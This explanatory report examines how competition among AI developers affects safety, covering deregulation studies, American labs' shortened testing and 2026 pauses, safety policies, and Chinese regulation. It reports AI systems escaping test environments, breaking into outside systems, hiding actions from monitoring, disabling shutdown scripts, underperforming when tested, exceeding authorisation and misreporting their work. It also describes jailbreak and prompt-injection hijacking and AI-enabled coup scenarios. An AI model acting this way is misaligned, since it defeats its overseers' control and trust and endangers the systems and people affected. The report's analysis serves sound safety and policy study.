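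The same framework shows what makes cooperation harder. A close race raises $c$, because a small saving on safety may be enough to take the lead. A less cautious company may underestimate the danger, which makes its rivals doubt that it will hold back. But Askell and colleagues accept that being first may matter less than people assume. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if this helps them a lot, a company loses little by taking its time. Askell and colleagues also note that a single-round model makes the problem look worse than it is, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly.

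### What happened in other industries

Several industries became more competitive when American governments removed economic regulations, which lets researchers check whether safety suffered. The results differ a good deal.

From the late 1990s, utilities that had charged regulated prices based on their costs sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that had to earn their revenue in competitive electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, to control for nationwide trends. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Another study found that output at these plants rose by 10 percentage points.

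Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns large profits while it runs and none while it is shut, so its owner has a strong reason to avoid incidents that would close it. The effect depends on a regulator that can order a shutdown, because electricity from a badly run reactor is the same as any other electricity and buyers would have no reason to avoid it.

However, the evidence that safety improved is shaky because such incidents are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in this research's data and methods and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a short comment. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither reports that it got worse.

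The United States stopped controlling competition between airlines in 1978 but continued to regulate their safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that the accident rate per flight was 54 percent lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. But the rate had already been falling for decades, and it stayed close to that trend after 1978, so deregulation probably neither caused the improvement nor stopped it.

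In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents. When an airline's operating margin rose by 5 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 5 percent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest. Competition could thus harm safety at individual airlines by reducing profits, even while the industry as a whole gets safer.

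New airlines also had a worse safety record. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 870,000 flights on the new jet carriers, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. This comparison rests on only three fatal accidents among 19 new carriers. In New York's emissions-testing market, new facilities were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by testing leniently.

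The clearest evidence that competition can increase risk comes from banking. American states once kept out banks from other states, and they lifted these barriers at different times. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used this timing, and each bank's distance from the states whose banks could now enter, to measure the competition facing 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. Under strong competition (the 75th percentile), a bank's share price was about 50 percent more volatile than under weak competition (the 25th), and its losses on its worst trading days were also about 50 percent larger.

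Competition cut the banks' profits and the value of their operating licences, so they had less to lose by failing. They also lent more to unfamiliar customers and moved into riskier business. Share prices measure the risk investors see, not actual bank failures. An earlier study of the same reforms found fewer bad loans after deregulation, but it compared whole states, so other differences between the states could explain its result.

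These studies suggest that competition does the most harm when it leaves companies with little to lose. A frontier developer that expects large profits for years has a reason to avoid an accident that would end them. A price war could weaken that reason, and a newcomer with few customers may never have had it. The nuclear result applies less well to AI, because no American regulator can shut down an AI developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Airlines and nuclear operators also had decades of experience with their technology, while AI developers release new models every few months.

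The biggest difference between these industries and AI is the kind of harm involved. The airline and nuclear studies count accidents or warning signs that occur often enough to compare. Hausman acknowledges that she could not measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one. An AI company might become very good at preventing the faults that lose it customers and still neglect a kind of harm that has never occurred.

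### What a single developer would lack

A developer with no competitors would escape most of the pressures described above. Customers could still buy less, so Askell and colleagues expect a monopoly to weaken but not remove the market's incentives for safety. A regulator would also have nothing to compare the developer with. If one company's model gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of tests and a rival's does so in 1 percent, the regulator knows the first could do better. With only one company, the regulator might think 5 percent is the best anyone can do.

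A monopoly would also create a single point of failure. If every hospital, bank and ministry used versions of the same model, one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, and none could switch to an equally good alternative. The government would depend on the same supplier for its own systems and much of its technical advice, which would make it reluctant to punish the company.

A state project would not solve this. Forethought expects a single project to have closer ties to the US government than several would, partly because a president has limited time to deal with AI companies. Those ties would give the project access to the state's other resources and leave the project and the government less able to check each other. People outside the project would probably also get less access to the best AI, since the project would have no rivals pushing it to sell better systems sooner and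 more cheaply.

The gravest danger is that someone uses the project to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) looks at AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials to obey them. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would not need their consent. The head of an AI project could also have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which might later run government offices or military robots. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or break into military systems.

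Rivals make each of these plans harder. They have the expertise to detect a hidden loyalty and models strong enough to counter an attack, and a company that withholds its best models from customers would lose business to them. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid centralising development unless they must to reduce other risks. It still sees a serious danger when several companies are equally capable, since a head of state might pressure all of them. The argument depends on AI being far more capable than today's, and the first two plans depend on governments or armed forces having put it in charge of important work.

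### The case for one project

People who favour centralisation reply that these dangers must be weighed against the danger of losing control of AI. If five projects each had an independent 5 percent risk of losing control, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23 percent. A single project would also have no domestic competitor to race against. Some supporters expect it to move much more slowly, which would leave more time for safety research.

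Security is another argument for centralisation, since a single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and the government could protect it with its best methods. Forethought agrees that a single project's models would probably be harder to steal, but expects foreign governments to put more effort into stealing them and perhaps to start sooner. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Instead of centralising, the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

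The effect on the race with China is also uncertain. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause later. But China might respond by centralising its own development, and a project that the United States had created to beat China would be politically difficult to stop.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. It admits this could be wrong if governments can't restrain a race between several companies, or if only a single project could be secure enough. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project.

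Forethought thinks that how well AI development is run matters more than whether there is one project or several, and describes designs that combine the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The first design relies on the central project continuing to obey its own rules once it is powerful, since a monopoly could stop sharing its models without losing anyone to a competitor. A company with rivals has to keep selling good models to survive.

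## What American developers have done under competition

Google demonstrated a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't offer it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google executives told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. But in January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google had created a fast track for reviewing whether products were fair and ethical, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Employees later told Bloomberg that one tester had begged the company not to launch Bard and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment. Google said responsible AI was still a top priority.

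Google had also been cautious for commercial reasons, since a chatbot threatened the search advertising that earned most of its money. But neither the law nor Google's technology changed much in those four months, so ChatGPT was very likely the main reason Google hurried.

### The response to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases". On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available for free. On February 2, it released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, to its highest-paying customers.

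OpenAI had already announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so R1 can't have brought that date forward by much. The safety documents are better evidence of haste. OpenAI published its safety report on deep research on February 25, more than three weeks after the first customers got the product. In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then probably the strongest model available, about three weeks before publishing the document that describes its safety tests. Google called the release experimental. The companies may have done all the tests on time, but outsiders couldn't check them during the first weeks that people were using the products.

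R1 also pushed OpenAI toward open weights. Altman promised an open-weight model at the end of March 2025, then postponed it twice. He announced the second delay on July 11, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, and said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. The model came out on August 5. OpenAI was thus willing to let a direct rival get a few weeks ahead before it released weights it could never take back.

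Anthropic responded to R1 mainly with a policy argument. Amodei wrote that the model made American chip controls more important, because a Chinese developer close behind could catch up if it had more chips.

### Shorter tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when no rival had a public model as strong. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

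In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Some had less than a week with o3, which was then OpenAI's next large reasoning model. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how the company combines such tests with in-depth reviews.

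Testing time fell as OpenAI's lead shrank, but it is a crude measure of safety effort. Automated tests can do overnight what once took a team several weeks, and a small update to a familiar model needs less study than GPT-4 did. Automation is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

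### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Four days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. A model with "High" capability in a field such as hacking must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

One section of the policy covers a rival that releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. When it announced the policy, OpenAI shortened this to "we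 may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI reasons that safeguards achieve less once a rival has none. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing. This makes sense for misuse, because people with bad intentions will choose the least protected model they can find. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts against its own developer's wishes, since one company's loss of control doesn't make another's less harmful. The clause still covers every danger the policy tracks, including AI that speeds up its own development.

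Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and named as a critic Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. One weakness is that the clause allows OpenAI to compare its safeguards with those of the most careless rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20 percent. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 30 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The only remaining limit on such a large reduction would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

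Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect comparable models. OpenAI doesn't promise to announce publicly each time this changes the group's judgment.

OpenAI's main 2026 announcements about its strongest models report stricter safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking capability and required stronger protection for its release.

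### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the exceptions to this commitment grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI published its own such clause six months later. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026.

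Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with promises that depend on competitors. Most of these promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines, for now, as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
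| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic about the same or less | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The first promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would use its lead for safety, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the policy doesn't define how long a lead must be to count as significant.

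The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover that case, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. In May 2026 four American companies were within about four months of each other, so the first highly capable model could easily arrive in such a race. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It kept the appendix on competitors in the version that took effect on July 8.

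In the policy, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and a responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

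Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The American government had turned against regulation. Some safeguards the old policy referred to might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND, a research organisation, considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" for anyone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a very expensive pause.

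Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse without anyone noticing, though it writes the reports and sets the goals itself.

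Critics doubted that transparency would make up for the lost pledge. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, a director at METR, who liked the reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company accepts a little more danger each time without reaching a clear limit. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause might also have alarmed governments into acting, which a report probably wouldn't do. Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

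They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's example does seem to have encouraged other developers to make commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023, and eleven companies besides Anthropic had done so by early 2026. OpenAI's later statements don't fit the worry that others would weaken their commitments well. In September 2026 it promised to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping our development or deployment". It didn't make the promise conditional on being ahead of its competitors, although it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

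The Defense Department was also pressing Anthropic in February over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic's explanation focuses on competitors, and its 2024 exception shows that it had been worried about them for some time, but outsiders can't tell how much the dispute contributed.

### The pauses of 2026

The most visible acts of restraint came a few months later, while rivals were close behind. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models in testing had broken into other organisations' systems. The table shows what the two companies then held back.

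| What the company held back | For how long | What rivals released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, reported on August 18 | Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported on August 31 | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
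| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released, replaced on November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. If it flags a serious breach and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many experiments were still on hold when it wrote the paper. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and also stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

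OpenAI's restraint didn't keep its best model off the market for long. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after describing the August pause and two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

OpenAI also advertised Astra as its "most aligned model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results on its own test, but publishing them suggests that the company saw obedience as something customers would pay for, as one would expect when buyers can notice a failure.

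The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut them off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on October 1 and told the public on October 23.

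OpenAI's rivals kept launching products in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first with restricted access. Neither company is known to have slowed down because OpenAI had. But their products were presumably almost finished by then, and eleven days is little time to change a plan.

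The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified this by late October.

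### What the restraint cost

GPT-6.1 Astra was the only finished model that OpenAI held back. In late September OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra on an unspecified day in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

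The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's position much. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports, using the company's figures, that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percent on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for speeding up AI development, and the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

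By a rough calculation, the two training pauses lost little ground to competitors. They lasted 25 days in total. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the loss would be about one point even if all progress had stopped. It was probably smaller, because OpenAI kept some of its research going in August. For comparison, the four leading American companies were within about four points of one another in May.

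The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks even in a close race. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for six months, when three or four rivals could pass it. Anthropic's February policy addresses such long delays, so its argument that no company can sustain them alone is still untested.

Concern about customers may also have influenced OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1. A model that exceeds its instructions and reports its work badly is unpleasant to use, so OpenAI had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to hold it back. Delaying a popular model because of a danger its customers would never notice would be a stronger test of a company's restraint.

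### Separating competition from everything else

None of these cases isolates the effect of competition. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it had just had serious security incidents, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the large AI companies, and six of those companies were about to sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Investors also had reasons to push for both caution and speed. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until 2027, while Anthropic was days from its own listing when GPT-6.2 came out. A new accident could have disrupted OpenAI's fundraising or Anthropic's listing, and so could appearing to fall behind.

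It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of competition in the earlier cases. Tests got shorter as rivals caught up, but automation also improved in the same years. Anthropic weakened its pledge during a close race, but the Pentagon was also pressuring it, and the administration opposed regulation. The companies' own explanations are only moderately useful, because a company can blame its rivals to justify an unpopular decision or cite safety to excuse a late product.

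A better comparison would use a rival's unexpected arrival. R1 might work, because it suddenly put pressure on reasoning models but much less on, say, the same companies' video generators. Suppose that after R1, average testing time fell from 60 days to 40 for reasoning models and from 60 to 50 for video generators. Automation and other changes common to both would explain ten of the 20 days lost for reasoning models, and competition from R1 would explain the other ten. The study of competition among American banks used a similar method.

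To do this for AI, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, when testers first got access to it, and which tests the company dropped or added. Developers rarely publish all of this. Only five American companies lead the field, and each releases a handful of important models a year, so one unusual launch could change the result. Measuring the effect of an accident would require a separate comparison between developers that had similar accidents, some with a long lead over their rivals and some with a short one, but in 2026 every company that paused had rivals close behind it.

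For now, much of the case against competition rests on theory and expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks that AI could pose in the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before most of the events described here.

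The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical countermeasures in place, their estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent, while their estimates for five other risks stayed above 10 percent. The experts apparently considered the dangers of competition easier to reduce than some other risks.

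These figures are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The financial threshold is also far easier to reach than a million deaths, so experts could give a high rating without expecting many people to die. More importantly, because the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, the experts estimated how much damage such a race might do. They weren't asked whether competition makes developers less careful.

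## What Chinese developers do about safety

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and said the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. The heads of American companies describe similar aims. The Chinese government talks mostly about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and offices, so Chinese companies may be in a race that their government hasn't fully joined.

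### Whether the state wants the same thing

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that China treats AI as infrastructure. It counts 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek. It also argues that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most industrial purposes. If Chinese officials agree, being a few months behind does them little harm, and they have less reason to push companies to skip safety tests. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, calls the contest "a decade-long play" and thinks this explains why Beijing tightens regulation, accepts slower model releases and resists imports of Nvidia chips.

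In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and one of its members said China was racing towards AGI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) doesn't go that far, but it warns that the Communist Party wants AI as a source of national strength, which limits what individual companies and scientists can do. On that view, a cautious Chinese company might not be able to stay cautious if the Party wanted speed.

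The public evidence better fits the view that China is prioritizing deployment. But a country short of advanced chips would probably do that whatever its long-term ambitions, so China's current priorities don't reveal what it would do with more chips. Chinese officials have also noticed the possibility of a runaway race. In its latest safety framework, the government says AI is already beginning to improve itself and asks whether people will keep control of the process.

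### What the law requires

China's main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. A company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. If the service produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities.

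A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, and personal or commercial rights. Political requirements are a growing part of China's technical standards for AI, according to a July 2026 study summarised by Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

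A model can pass such a test and still be good at writing malware. But the rules make companies employ people to test models before release, and the same staff could test for worse dangers. The rules also let the state delay products. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, finished the rules, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* recounts.

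The biggest gap is in how the rules treat open weights. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that a company only publishes for download abroad. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Chinese companies treated such releases as research tools and as a way to catch up with American rivals.

Newer rules deal more directly with loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two economic ministries issued a policy on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters it would be the first in the world.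 The committee that writes such standards discussed 16 other proposals that May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

### The national safety framework

That committee, TC260, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework isn't law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

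The 2024 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework said that AI could make it easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. According to People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the 2025 version explained that models may learn the basics of such weapons from their training data, which terrorists could exploit. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risks.

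The same document calls innovation the "first priority" in a sentence that also gives development and safety equal weight. It lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points to other items that American lists lack, such as threats to the state's ideology and "cognitive warfare". The article also describes the framework's advice that each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a person should approve its riskiest actions, and that its owner should cancel its credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

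Catastrophic risk has quickly become a higher priority for Chinese officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

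### Promises and published tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and disclose what the models can and can't do. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers.

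The most detailed Chinese plan for frontier risks was published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, rather than by one of the leading companies. The plan uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. It says developers should strengthen protections and restrict release when a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend the model's development or use when it crosses a red line. The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, deception and self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

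Commercial developers published much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models, according to Actualno. This figure somewhat understates how much testing the companies do, because some tests stay private and a company may test a model once and then release many small variants of it. It is also hard to say how unusual the figure is without the same count for American companies.

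Several companies changed their approach to safety in the second half of 2026. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) report a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, curbs on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### DeepSeek's release levels

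On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account.

DeepSeek says that before it publishes any model, it will test it without the filters that protect its own website, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. According to iFeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work. It distinguishes a model that tends to deceive people from one that could but shows no tendency to. DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with other developers' models.

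| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis of the remaining risk, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and an internally documented safety margin below DeepSeek's limit |

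For L2, DeepSeek will also consider releasing a model in stages, according to IThome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

This is a substantial policy for a company that gives away its best models, but the level it assigns to a model depends on what rivals have released. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model in January, and another company publishes stronger weights in March. DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the extra analysis, although it is as dangerous as before. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals has the same weakness. A single company without such a policy could keep raising the reference point for every company that has a policy.

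The strictest level may also rarely apply, because a Chinese developer four to eight months behind the frontier will mostly build L1 and L2 models, whose weights it can publish after review. An internal committee of at least seven people does the review. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, law and products, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek bases its limits mainly on expert judgement, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had crossed one.

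### What outside testers found

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. It asked for help with tasks such as phishing and malware, using publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. The DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100 percent of tests and the American models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models easier to hijack, an attack where someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make an agent steal data or run malicious code.

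CAISI belongs to the US government, which wants customers to prefer American models. It tested the DeepSeek models without the filters used on the company's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights also gets the models without those filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models, also has open weights, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The result is more than a year old and covers only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, whose new policy requires tests under similar conditions.

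Seoul Shinmun's *키미도 탈출… AI 보안 ‘죄수의 딜레마’ 갇힌 미중* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 found a configuration error while an American security firm was testing it, reached the internet and used information from the software site GitHub to solve its task. It didn't break into anything. Outlook India describes a similar escape from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the two accounts may concern the same incident. American models had done worse that summer, so this is weak evidence that Chinese models are harder to control.

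Safety comparisons between companies depend on the criteria used. In December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all scored in the D range, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. Companies score higher on the index for publishing policies and being open about them, which the institute acknowledges is less common in China, where companies also rely more on state regulation.

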